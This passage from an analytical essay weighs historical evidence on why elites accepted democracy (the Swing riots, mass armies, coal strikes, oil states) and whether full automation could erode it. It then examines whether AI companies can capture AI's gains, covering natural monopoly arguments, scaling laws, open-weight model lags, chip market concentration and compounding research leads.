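Farm laborers had recently burned haystacks and smashed threshing machines across much of southern and eastern England in the Swing riots. *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) tested whether the riots made voters more willing to accept reform. Nearly all of the 2,818 riots took place between the general elections of 1830 and 1831, and the second election was effectively a referendum on reform. Across England's 244 constituencies, each additional riot within 10 kilometers raised the share of seats that reformers won by about half a percentage point,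 after accounting for how the constituency had voted before.

Riots more than 50 kilometers away had no clear effect. The riots also did not predict the 1830 election result, so they were probably not just concentrated in places that already favored reform. Reformers' share of seats in the average constituency rose from 42.9 percent in 1830 to 56.6 percent in 1831. Aidt and Franck attribute about half of this rise to the riots, but the effect they calculate is 5.2 of the 13.7 percentage points, or closer to two-fifths.

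They also used travel time from the village in Kent where the riots began. The riots spread along the roads from there, so travel time helps predict where riots occurred for reasons unrelated to local politics. The resulting estimates were two to five times as large, enough to explain the reformers' whole gain. Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, argues that the estimates are larger because they ignore how the effect of riots varied. He concludes that the historical evidence does not support the claim that the riots were instrumental in passing the act.

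Aidt and Franck, the two original researchers, also found a smaller role for fear in Parliament itself. *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* studies a vote in March 1831, when the bill survived by 302 to 301. Petitions and peaceful meetings influenced members of Parliament more than violence did. Violence in cities had some effect, but the rural riots had none. Members were also more likely to support the bill if their counties would gain seats. With a majority of one, any of these influences could have been decisive.

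The act also fits the theory poorly because the rioters did not get the vote. The electorate grew only from 2 or 3 percent of the English population to between 4 and 6 percent. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, extending the vote to a minority does nothing to reassure the poor. The reform looks more like an attempt to win over the middle class before it could join forces with the poor.

Later reforms are better evidence for the theory. The 1867 act followed a recession and riots in London's Hyde Park, and it made working-class voters the majority in every urban constituency. Sweden's conservatives accepted full democracy in 1918, when workers were protesting at home and revolutions had broken out in Russia and Germany. Ideals alone cannot easily explain this timing, since arguments for political equality had circulated among educated Europeans for over a century.

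Party advantage also does not explain the 1867 act well. The Conservatives who passed it enlarged the electorate by 145 percent in the towns but only 45 percent in the countryside, where they were strongest, and lost the next election. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values mattered more for women's right to vote, which is a large exception because women are half the population.

### Armies of conscripts

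Mass armies gave rulers another reason to bargain with ordinary people. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) explains why such armies required railroads. Before railroads, soldiers could march, but their food had to come from nearby land or by wagon, so an army of millions would soon have starved. With trains, countries could mobilize a tenth of their population.

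Onorato and colleagues use data on thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. Armies became much larger after 1859, when France first made major use of trains in a war, and smaller after 1970, as guided missiles improved. The researchers find no significant jump across countries after the French Revolution of 1789, which historians often credit with creating the mass army. Countries with more miles of railroad also mobilized more of their people. This is good evidence about the size of armies, but it does not test whether soldiers got the vote in return for serving.

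The evidence linking war to voting rights is mostly about timing. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026), a review of why democracy spread and how AI might undermine it, notes that most European universal suffrage laws passed around major wars. But rulers could also raise large armies without offering political rights. *Drafting the Great Army* (Rouanet and Piano, 2023) finds that Napoleon responded to widespread draft evasion by setting lower quotas in some regions than in others. He bargained over who had to serve but did not give up political power.

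Rich democracies have also cut their armies sharply since the 1970s, and none has taken the vote away from the men it no longer drafts. Even if mass armies helped create democracy, they do not seem necessary to preserve it, at least while governments still need workers and taxpayers.

### The miners who could stop everything

Mitchell's *Carbon democracy* (2009) traces workers' political power to the way coal moved. By 1900 most of an industrial country's energy came from a few coalfields and traveled along a few railroads and canals, so miners, railroad workers and dockers could cut it off. Miners also worked in small groups underground, far from any supervisor, which made organizing easier. Between 1881 and 1905, American coal miners went on strike about three times as often as the average worker in major industries.

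These strikes alarmed governments. After German miners walked out in 1889, Kaiser Wilhelm II abandoned Bismarck's hard line on labor and called an international conference on working conditions. About 260,000 British miners began a strike on the day the conference opened in 1890, threatening to shut down factories across the north of England.

Oil needed fewer workers than coal, and pipelines and tankers carried it past many of the places where coal workers could have stopped it. *McJihad* (Morris, 2017) summarizes Mitchell's further claim that the rise of oil was used to undercut democracy. The British record supports this claim for workers' bargaining power but not for voting rights. Britain had more than a million coal miners in 1920. They lost the 1926 strike, yet two years later Parliament gave women the vote on the same terms as men. Miners lost another strike in 1985, after the government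 had stockpiled coal. The industry then almost disappeared, and former miners kept the vote but had much less influence over their pay.

This is somewhat reassuring about automation because it shows that a group can keep its political rights after losing its economic leverage, but Britain still needed most of its other workers.

### People whom elites needed but did not enfranchise

Acemoglu and Robinson describe the American evidence as "more mixed". Nearly all white men in the United States could vote by the 1850s, before most of the country had industrialized and without a serious threat of revolution. The economic historians Stanley Engerman and Kenneth Sokoloff offer a better explanation: new western states were short of people and used the vote to attract settlers.

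This fits a broader theory by David Stasavage, which Risse summarizes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Past, Present, and Future of Democracy*. The theory holds that rulers have tended to seek consent where people could leave and where only the people themselves knew what they owned and produced. The early American case therefore counts against fear of revolution as the main reason elites shared power, but it supports the idea that rulers share power with people they need.

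The American South is harder for the break view to explain. Landowners there depended heavily on Black workers, but from about 1890 southern states used poll taxes, literacy tests and violence to take away the vote that Black men had won after the Civil War. The number of registered Black voters in Louisiana fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904. The South also shows that elites can sometimes take the vote back, whereas Acemoglu and Robinson's model assumes they cannot.

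The Soviet Union needed factory workers and a mass army too. The Communist Party banned opposition parties and independent unions, and in 1962 troops shot striking workers in Novocherkassk. When several hundred thousand coal miners went on strike in 1989, the government was less willing to shoot and made concessions. Workers had been just as essential to the economy in 1962, so their importance was not enough to protect them.

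These cases weaken the simple claim that people get political power when elites need their labor. But being needed may still be one of several things people usually require to win and hold power.

### What automation could take away

The narrower claim is enough to support an argument that democracy is in danger:

1. Elites accepted democracy partly because refusing it could bring strikes, resistance to conscription or revolt.
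2. After full automation, a strike would stop nothing and a war would need few human soldiers.
3. Automated police and armed forces could make protests much cheaper to suppress.
4. Democracy would also threaten elites more. Most voters would depend on government payments, and dividing up the owners' wealth would no longer disrupt the work of a skilled labor force.

Conclusion: elites would have less reason to extend democracy where it does not exist, and more reason to undermine it where it does.

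In the earlier example, democracy costs each rich person 180 a year. If repression would cost 250, they accept democracy. If machines cut that cost to 100, they would save money by choosing repression. Full automation could also raise the cost of democracy above 180, since owners would receive more of the income before taxes and voters would want to tax more of it.

The third premise is that a ruler who wants to crush a protest needs the consent of soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse. In Petrograd in 1917, soldiers sent against demonstrators joined the revolt instead, and the tsar abdicated within days. Automated forces would not refuse on grounds of conscience unless designed to, so whoever controlled them would need far fewer people's agreement. The controller would still need the agreement of any people who commanded, supplied and repaired the machines, but it is easier to buy the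 loyalty of a few hundred specialists than that of an army.

Von Knebel adds that AI could help dictators find out what is happening in their own countries, which they have long struggled to do. If Stasavage is right that rulers sought consent partly to get information, AI surveillance would remove another reason to seek consent.

The argument is convincing about incentives but less so about what people would do. It treats elites as a single group, although American railroad owners spent much of their political effort fighting each other. The owner of one AI company may fear a dictatorship run by the owner of another, and elections and courts protect rich people from both rivals and rulers. This protection would be much weaker if one company or official controlled most of the machines.

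### Are oil states a preview?

No country has experienced full automation, but some governments already get most of their money from oil, which takes few workers to produce. In their 2025 essay series "The Intelligence Curse", Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments and companies that earn their income from AI would have little reason to invest in people, much as many oil states neglect their citizens.

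The usual theory, as Mitchell describes it, is that oil revenue can let a government keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression. In 2001, the political scientist Michael Ross used data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997 and found that countries more reliant on oil exports were less democratic. But comparing countries can mislead. Saudi Arabia, for example, was a monarchy before it exported oil and might still be one if nobody had found any.

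Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over much longer periods, in some cases back to the nineteenth century. They reported in 2011 that countries did not generally become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals, and if anything became more democratic.

Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that studying the long period as a whole hides a change. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then took over the industry, and in the data after that point oil does seem to make dictatorships less likely to become democracies. This plausibly reconciles the results, because the theory is about money that reaches the ruler. But it also means that the evidence for the theory comes from a few decades and a fairly small group of countries, many of them in the Middle East.

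The evidence that oil destroys existing democracies is weaker. Norway was a stable democracy when companies found oil there in 1969, and it put much of the revenue into a public fund. If AI works like oil, it may matter a great deal whether a country has accountable institutions before the money arrives.

Oil states also show that a government can share wealth without sharing power. Citizens of Qatar and Kuwait receive free health care and well-paid government jobs, while the ruling families keep control. Equatorial Guinea's rulers have also earned a great deal from oil, but most of its people have remained poor. Even the Gulf economies depend on workers, but foreigners do much of the work, and the rulers do not have to consult them because they can neither vote nor easily become citizens.

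AI income would differ from oil income because oil governments usually own the oil, while private companies own most advanced AI. A government would have to tax those companies, so officials might depend on a few companies instead of on millions of workers. The companies could demand favors in return, as American railroads did, or the government could take them over and become more like an oil state.

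### Would high incomes protect democracy?

In *Democratic capitalism at the crossroads*, Boix thinks democratic breakdown is unlikely in rich countries, even with much more automation. One reason is that extra money matters less to people who already have a lot, so the rich should mind redistribution less as they get richer. Boix notes that incomes are now ten to fifteen times higher than at the beginning of industrialization.

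The size of this effect depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If a dollar is worth exactly half as much to someone twice as rich, a tax that takes half of a person's income hurts equally at every income. Richard Layard and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the value of a dollar falls slightly faster, which implies that the same tax does about 45 percent less harm to someone ten times richer. This helps Boix's argument, but it assumes that people want money only for what it buys them. Someone who wants to control a country may want that control just as much after becoming a billionaire.

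Boix also finds that, in data from 1900 to 2017, richer and more equal countries were more likely to be democracies. Rich dictatorships were rare, and most were oil exporters, the main group of countries that got rich without needing many skilled citizens. In nearly every other rich country, high incomes depended on a large skilled workforce, so the data cannot show whether the incomes or the need for workers protected democracy. The oil exporters are a strong reason to doubt that high incomes alone would protect democracy after full automation.

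Boix worries that companies that hire few people may oppose spending on schools and health care that once gave them better workers. He is also concerned that the richest 0.01 percent of American households gave about 40 percent of federal campaign contributions in 2012, up from 10 to 15 percent before the early 1990s. He is more pessimistic about poorer countries, where automation could reduce incomes and voters often cannot remove their leaders.

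### Can voters act while they still have leverage?

Unlike the people who had to win the vote in the nineteenth century, voters in today's democracies already have it. If technology hurts enough of them, Boix expects elected politicians to respond, for example by retraining workers, taxing machines or even blocking some inventions. One of his proposals is to give every child some capital at birth but let them spend only the income from it.

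Retired people are an encouraging example of what the vote can do on its own. They do not strike or fight in wars, but democracies spend heavily on their pensions and health care because they vote. But they live in societies where younger people still work and serve in the army, so their case does not fully test what would happen if nobody's labor mattered.

Established institutions are also partly self-sustaining. Judges, officials and police officers usually follow the law because they expect others to do the same, and anyone who tries to cancel an election risks prison if too few people go along. Boix sees little evidence so far of democracies collapsing in developed countries.

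New democracies have been much more fragile. France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, took it away from 2.8 million of them in 1850, and had a coup the following year. After the First World War, 28 countries had competitive elections and votes for all men, but by 1940 only 13 did. Most of the democracies that failed still depended on human workers and soldiers, so democracy can collapse without automation. Von Knebel cites a study finding that only about a fifth of democracies that start to become more autocratic avoid complete breakdown.

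Acemoglu and Robinson's theory suggests that if workers' leverage is temporary, they should not settle for payments that AI's owners or a future government could stop once that leverage is gone. Neither a company's promise to share its profits nor a benefit that a legislature can cancel would protect them well. Shares that people own outright and constitutional limits on who can command automated forces would be harder to take away. But these still depend on someone being willing to enforce them, so voters would have to keep control of the enforcers as well as the money.

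## Returns to compute: can the owners of AI keep the gains?

If most of AI's value goes to the people who use it, its owners will have less money to spend on politics, and voters will have less reason to tax them. Users got most of the value of earlier technologies. William Nordhaus's *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) estimated that American innovators kept only about 2.2 percent of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. The diffusion view predicts a similar split for AI.

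### How little innovators used to keep

An invention that lowers costs can benefit customers through lower prices or the innovator through higher profits. Nordhaus compared productivity, prices and profits in American business outside farming. He estimated that about 7 percent of a new cost saving at first became extra profit, and judged that this profit then shrank by about 20 percent a year as competitors caught up. In simplified form:

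share kept = initial share × discount rate ÷ (discount rate + yearly shrinkage of the extra profit)

Suppose an invention saves $100 million a year forever. At a discount rate of 9 percent a year, those savings are worth about $1.1 billion today. The innovator's share starts at $7 million a year but shrinks over time, so it is worth only about $24 million today, or 2.2 percent of the total.

AI's owners could therefore keep more of the value by taking a larger share at first or by holding on to it for longer. If an AI company started with 30 percent of the value and competitors eroded its profit by only 5 percent a year, it would keep about 19 percent.

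Nordhaus's figure is an average, so some innovators may have kept far more. Much productivity growth also comes from public research and better management, which no company could have charged for. Companies therefore probably kept more than 2.2 percent of the value of inventions they owned. His method also treats high pay for inventors as a cost rather than a profit. The customers who received the other 98 percent included companies, whose shareholders may have been rich. If AI added $50 trillion a year to world output, even 2.2 percent of that would be $1.1 trillion.

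### Three limits that AI companies may escape

Kshirsagar argues that three limits stopped the owners of earlier networks, even monopolists, from keeping their users' gains. He thinks AI companies, and especially the large cloud companies that work with them, can escape all three.

| Limit on the owner | Railroads, electric utilities and telecom carriers | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | They charged for freight, kilowatt-hours or bandwidth, and regulators eventually capped many of the rates | They charge for use, and no regulator caps the rates |
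| Knowledge of customers' business | They could see how much a customer shipped or used, but not which farms, factories or websites were most profitable | They can see what customers ask the models to do and which products are growing |
| Ability to compete with customers | Farming or manufacturing needed different skills and equipment | They already sell office software and other products that use AI |

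Suppose a startup sells a tool that drafts contracts, using a model it rents from a large AI company. The AI company can see that the startup's use is doubling every month and add contract drafting to its own office software, which millions of people already use. Kshirsagar contrasts this with the cloud services of the 2010s. Netflix rented Amazon's servers but wrote the software that made its service valuable, whereas the contract startup rents the model that does most of the drafting.

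The argument about prices is the weakest of the three. Charging by use does not by itself give a company a large share of its customers' gains, since electric utilities charged by use too. American railroads also kept only a minority of the gains in 1890, when regulators had little power over rates. What matters is how high AI companies can set their prices, and competition has been pushing prices down. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, point out that the price of OpenAI's best public model fell from $10 to $1.25 per million tokens of input during 2025, while the model improved. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

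Kshirsagar's points about knowledge and entry are stronger, although he gives more evidence that AI companies could copy their customers than that they have done so on a large scale. Customers can protect themselves by switching to another model, but only while others are nearly as good. Entering a new business may also get easier as AI improves. A railroad that wanted to farm would have had to hire farmers, but after full automation, an AI company could enter law or accounting without hiring lawyers or accountants.

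Kshirsagar also describes developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI as subordinate to the cloud companies that invest in them. Anthropic's founders kept a majority of the votes when it listed on the stock market, which counts against this. But Amazon and Google will still get much of Anthropic's revenue because of its spending commitments.

### How long chips stay useful

The public often benefited from earlier infrastructure even when its investors lost their money. Kshirsagar notes that railroad track from the 1880s was still useful in the 1920s, and that much of the fiber-optic cable from the 1990s still carries internet traffic. If AI chips last only one to three years, as he estimates, a crash would leave little for newcomers to buy.

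Chips have lasted longer than that so far. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, reports that cloud companies retired several older models seven to nine years after launch. At one research center, staff replaced fewer than 1 percent of chips a year. Some people believe that about 9 percent of AI chips fail each year, but Zeoli says this figure counts interruptions to a training run, most of which a restart can fix.

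Older chips have also kept earning money. The cloud company CoreWeave has rented out A100 chips, which Nvidia launched in 2020, under a contract that runs into 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*. The H100, from 2022, rented for $3.28 an hour in September 2026, about half the price of the newer B200, according to 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026). An H100 draws about 0.7 kilowatts, so at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity costs roughly 7 cents an hour, plus cooling. Because the rent is so much higher than that, an owner would have little reason to switch the chip off unless they were very short of power or space.

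These rents are weaker evidence about what would happen in a crash, because they come from a boom in which many companies could not get enough new chips. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) points out that a working chip can be economically obsolete if a newer one does the same job much more cheaply. The shortage may already be easing. 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) reports that H100 rents had risen by nearly 60 percent in the year to late November, but The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply in the last few weeks of that period.

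A buyer of old chips also needs power, cooling and expertise. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) argues that the companies able to buy used chips after a crash would mostly be the same ones trying to sell them. These requirements are a serious obstacle for a startup that wants to own its equipment, but less so for one that can rent. The computer scientist David Bader estimates in *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) that chips are good for training models for only 18 to 24 months but can run trained models for users for longer. After a crash, old chips could therefore make existing open-weight models very cheap to run, even if they were little help in training better ones.

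Short-lived chips also give their owner less protection from competition than railroad track did, because a newcomer with enough money can buy the latest chips too.

### Is AI a natural monopoly?

The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra argued in 2025 that economies of scale and scope in compute, data and talent push the market for AI models toward concentration, according to a summary by Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman go further and think AI may well be a natural monopoly. Their argument, as Goldstein and Salib present it, is:

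1. Training a leading model costs a great deal, while answering one more question costs little.
2. The average cost of an answer therefore falls as a company gains users, so one company can serve the market more cheaply than two.
3. More users also provide more data, which the company can use to improve its model and attract still more users.

Conclusion: without intervention, one or a few companies will dominate the market and be able to overcharge for AI.

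Narechania and Sitaraman want governments to consider regulating prices, paying for competitors or building a public alternative before the industry consolidates.

Goldstein and Salib reply that training costs are small relative to the market. They describe a model that costs $1 billion to train and $5 billion to run for its users, and that brings in $10 billion. How many similar companies a market of that size could support depends on how much money is left after serving users:

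number of companies = (total revenue − cost of serving users) ÷ cost of training a model = (10 − 5) ÷ 1 = 5

This supports Goldstein and Salib's claim that competition can survive, but not quite the claim in their title. The market is still a natural monopoly under the usual definition, because one company could serve all of it for $6 billion, while two would need $7 billion between them to cover training a model each. Goldstein and Salib have a good answer to the practical worry that this duplication is wasteful. They argue that competition between developers has produced improvements worth far more than the extra training cost.

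The result also depends on training costs growing no faster than the market. If training cost $5 billion and nothing else changed, there would be room for only one company. The $1 billion figure is speculative, and a company has to pay for researchers and failed experiments as well as its final training run.

Goldstein and Salib doubt that user data still matters much. Developers now improve models mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with answers that a computer can check and learns from its successes. This depends more on good problems than on many users. But Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that companies with closed models could gain an advantage by applying reinforcement learning directly to user feedback. If that works well, the third step of the natural-monopoly argument becomes plausible again.

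Even if user data helps, customers may not all want the same model. One person may prefer Claude's writing while another prefers ChatGPT for mathematics, and many companies pay for both. New developers have also overtaken established ones. In 2017 Google had the money, the computers and the design behind modern language models, but OpenAI and Anthropic pulled ahead of it for a time.

### Why followers can catch up

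Goldstein and Salib's most important argument is about diminishing returns to compute. Performance follows a power law, which means that multiplying compute by a given factor always reduces a model's error by the same percentage. In 2020, the OpenAI researcher Jared Kaplan and colleagues found roughly this relationship for language models:

error = constant × compute^(−0.05)

Here "error" measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. Ten times as much compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), which cuts it by about 11 percent. A hundred times as much cuts it by 21 percent. Halving the error would take about a million times as much compute. A company that can buy only a tenth of the leader's compute therefore has an error only about 12 percent higher.

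Followers also benefit from better methods, which have roughly halved the compute needed for a given level of performance every eight months. If that continues, the cost of matching today's leading model will fall as follows:

| Delay | Follower's training cost, as a share of the leader's |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 71% |
| 8 months | 50% |
| 12 months | 35% |
| 24 months | 13% |

Goldstein and Salib say that training a model to match the best one is cheap six months later. By these figures, it would still cost about 60 percent as much as training the original. To save most of the money, a follower would have to wait longer or accept a slightly worse model.

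Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model that cost about $5 million to train and was much better than GPT-4, which had cost OpenAI more than $100 million. But V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, and the $5 million excludes the cost of the research behind it. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge the omission and reply that anyone can now repeat the training for around that price. This is a good argument about latecomers, but somebody still has to pay for the research first.

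A small difference in error can also matter a great deal. If two investment firms trade against each other, the one with slightly better forecasts may take most of the profit, and the same could be true of two companies racing to discover a drug. But for work such as translating a manual, most customers would use last year's model at a fraction of the price. Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up", because they make each task cheap while the best closed models move on to more valuable ones.

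This competition would not necessarily keep AI companies small. Goldstein and Salib imagine a world economy of $672 trillion in 2045, in which four AI companies each have revenue of $10 trillion. If competition held their profits to 1 percent of revenue, about the same as a grocery store's, each would earn $100 billion. Those profits would be a modest share of the economy, but companies that large could still have a lot of political influence, as American railroads did even when they could barely pay their debts.

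### How far behind the followers are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones by finding the day a public closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a common scale. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

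| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo (2026) | 175 |

Epoch AI uses a different scale and finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months.

Some benchmarks probably overstate how good open models are. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were about 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions, but 8 to 10 months behind on tests with secret questions. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions, deliberately or by accident.

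These lags are short enough to limit what the leaders can charge for most work. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot charged half as much for that model as Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 5.5, although an independent tester scored the two at 55 and 58. Nordhaus estimated that innovators lost about 20 percent of their extra profit each year, and AI developers may be losing theirs much faster.

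All these comparisons leave out unreleased models. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than their public ones. Followers are therefore further behind the best existing models than Raschka's figures suggest, as he acknowledges. A company that keeps its best model to itself can't charge customers for it, but it can use the model for its own research or to build products that compete with its customers' products.

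Keeping models private could also slow followers down if they have been catching up through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September 2026, US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters quotes one unnamed American official as saying that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

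This dispute matters for Goldstein and Salib's argument because the leader can slow down followers that rely mainly on distillation by restricting access to its model. Followers that rely mainly on cheaper training methods can catch up without that access. Ergo is almost three months further behind than Kimi, but this is only weak evidence that followers rely mainly on distillation, because the two developers differ in many other ways.

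### Concentration is higher in chips than in models

Competition between developers does not guarantee that customers get the gains, because the developers' suppliers might take them. Suppose customers pay a developer $100 and it spends $80 of that on computing. Competition with other developers can reduce the remaining $20, but not the $80 paid to suppliers.

Akimitsu measures concentration at each stage of AI production with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which American antitrust agencies use:

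index = 10,000 × sum of (each supplier's market share)²

A single supplier gives an index of 10,000, and four equal suppliers give 2,500. The agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

| Stage | Largest share | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of leading models | 19% for the largest developer | About 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% for the three largest companies | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory | About 57% for the largest company | 4,174 |
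| Advanced chip packaging | 90% for TSMC | 8,100 |
| The most advanced chip-printing machines | 100% for ASML | About 10,000 |

One company also supplies about 86 percent of AI chips, which alone implies an index of at least 7,400.

The figure for models is probably too low. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers switch easily between models, and its users are unusually willing to try cheap ones. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 percent of activity there in July 2026, which can't be true of AI use as a whole. Akimitsu warns that the data do not cover the whole market. The cloud figure covers all cloud services, not only AI. Wheeler's claim that three companies control two-thirds of compute, as quoted in Broadband Breakfast, is also about American cloud computing in general.

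Even so, the difference between chips and models is too large for these problems to explain. Goldstein and Salib agree that the chip and cloud markets look more concentrated than the market for models, but they don't assume this will last. Google already makes its own AI chips, and AMD and Intel are trying to take business from Nvidia. If the chip makers keep their position, AI developers could earn little, as the diffusion view holds, without customers getting nearly all the gains.

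Some suppliers have power even though their products are cheap. China produces about 99 percent of the world's low-purity gallium, a metal used in some chips. If gallium accounts for 0.1 percent of a chip's cost, a tenfold rise in its price makes the chip only 0.9 percent more expensive. But a manufacturer that can't get any gallium can't make the chip. In 2024 China banned gallium exports to the United States. Governments can use this power to withhold supplies more easily than shareholders can, and antitrust agencies in other countries can do little about it.

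AI is also more concentrated by country than by company. American and Chinese organizations released 147 of the 164 leading models Akimitsu counts for 2025. Even vigorous competition among a dozen companies may do little to spread power among countries if nearly all of those companies are American or Chinese.

### How a small lead could become a large one

So far, followers have caught up because the leader's progress has not made theirs much harder. That could change if AI systems take over AI research.

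*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5 times a year, while better methods have made that compute about three times as effective each year. Improvements after the main training add roughly another factor of three. Human research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year. Once AI can do researchers' work, total research effort could grow much faster, and the paper argues that a century of technological progress could then take less than a decade.

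Faster progress would make a given lead more valuable, even if the follower never fell further behind in time. Suppose two companies make the same discoveries in the same order, but one is always three months behind. The length of tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, has been doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the leader's model can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as the follower's. If progress were ten times as fast, task length would double about every 11 days, and the same three-month lead would let the leader's model handle tasks about 320 times as long. A customer might not notice the first difference, but the second is as large as the difference between a person who can work alone for an hour and one who can work alone for two months.

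The lead could also lengthen. Followers have benefited from methods that researchers published, carried to new jobs or described to friends. If a company's AI systems discover better methods, the company could keep those methods secret more easily, and its rivals would no longer see their costs halve every eight months. The company could also spend its larger profits on more chips, which would speed up its research.

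This is the most serious challenge to Goldstein and Salib's argument, but a runaway lead is not inevitable. Three things could prevent one:

- **Research could get harder faster than AI improves.** If each doubling of research effort brings less than one doubling of progress, automated research will speed things up for a while and then slow down.
- **Experiments need compute.** A million AI researchers would still have to share a limited number of chips, so a company with better ideas but no more chips might not get far ahead.
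- **Rivals could automate too.** If several companies automate research within a few weeks of each other, none of them may have much time to pull away.

If AI progressed at ten times its current pace, though, even a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's rate. That might be enough for the leading company to enter its customers' markets, or to offer a government military or surveillance tools that no one else could match. The company could then gain political power before it had earned much from selling AI.

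### Signs of a compounding lead

If leads are starting to compound, followers should fall further behind, in months as well as in ability, and the same company should stay in front for longer. Epoch AI's two estimates of the lag rose from three months to four, but the change is small and the estimates cover different periods. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out. In October 2026, according to Willison, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Moonshot all scored between 53 and 58 on one widely used index, which does not suggest that any company had a runaway lead.

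A more direct sign would be AI systems that repeatedly invent better training methods without human help. In Epoch AI's October 2026 test, models fell well short of a recent method developed by people. If later models match such methods across many problems, and their developers' progress then speeds up, the case for compounding will be much stronger. Prices could be another sign. A company with a growing lead could charge more for its best model, or stop selling it because using it internally became more profitable.

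That last possibility makes public comparisons unreliable when they would matter most. If a leading company stopped releasing its best models, open-weight models would soon catch up with the ones it had released. Raschka's measure would show the gap closing, even if the real gap was growing quickly. To notice this in time, governments or outside auditors would need to test the models that companies use only internally, and to know how much compute those companies spend on AI-run research.
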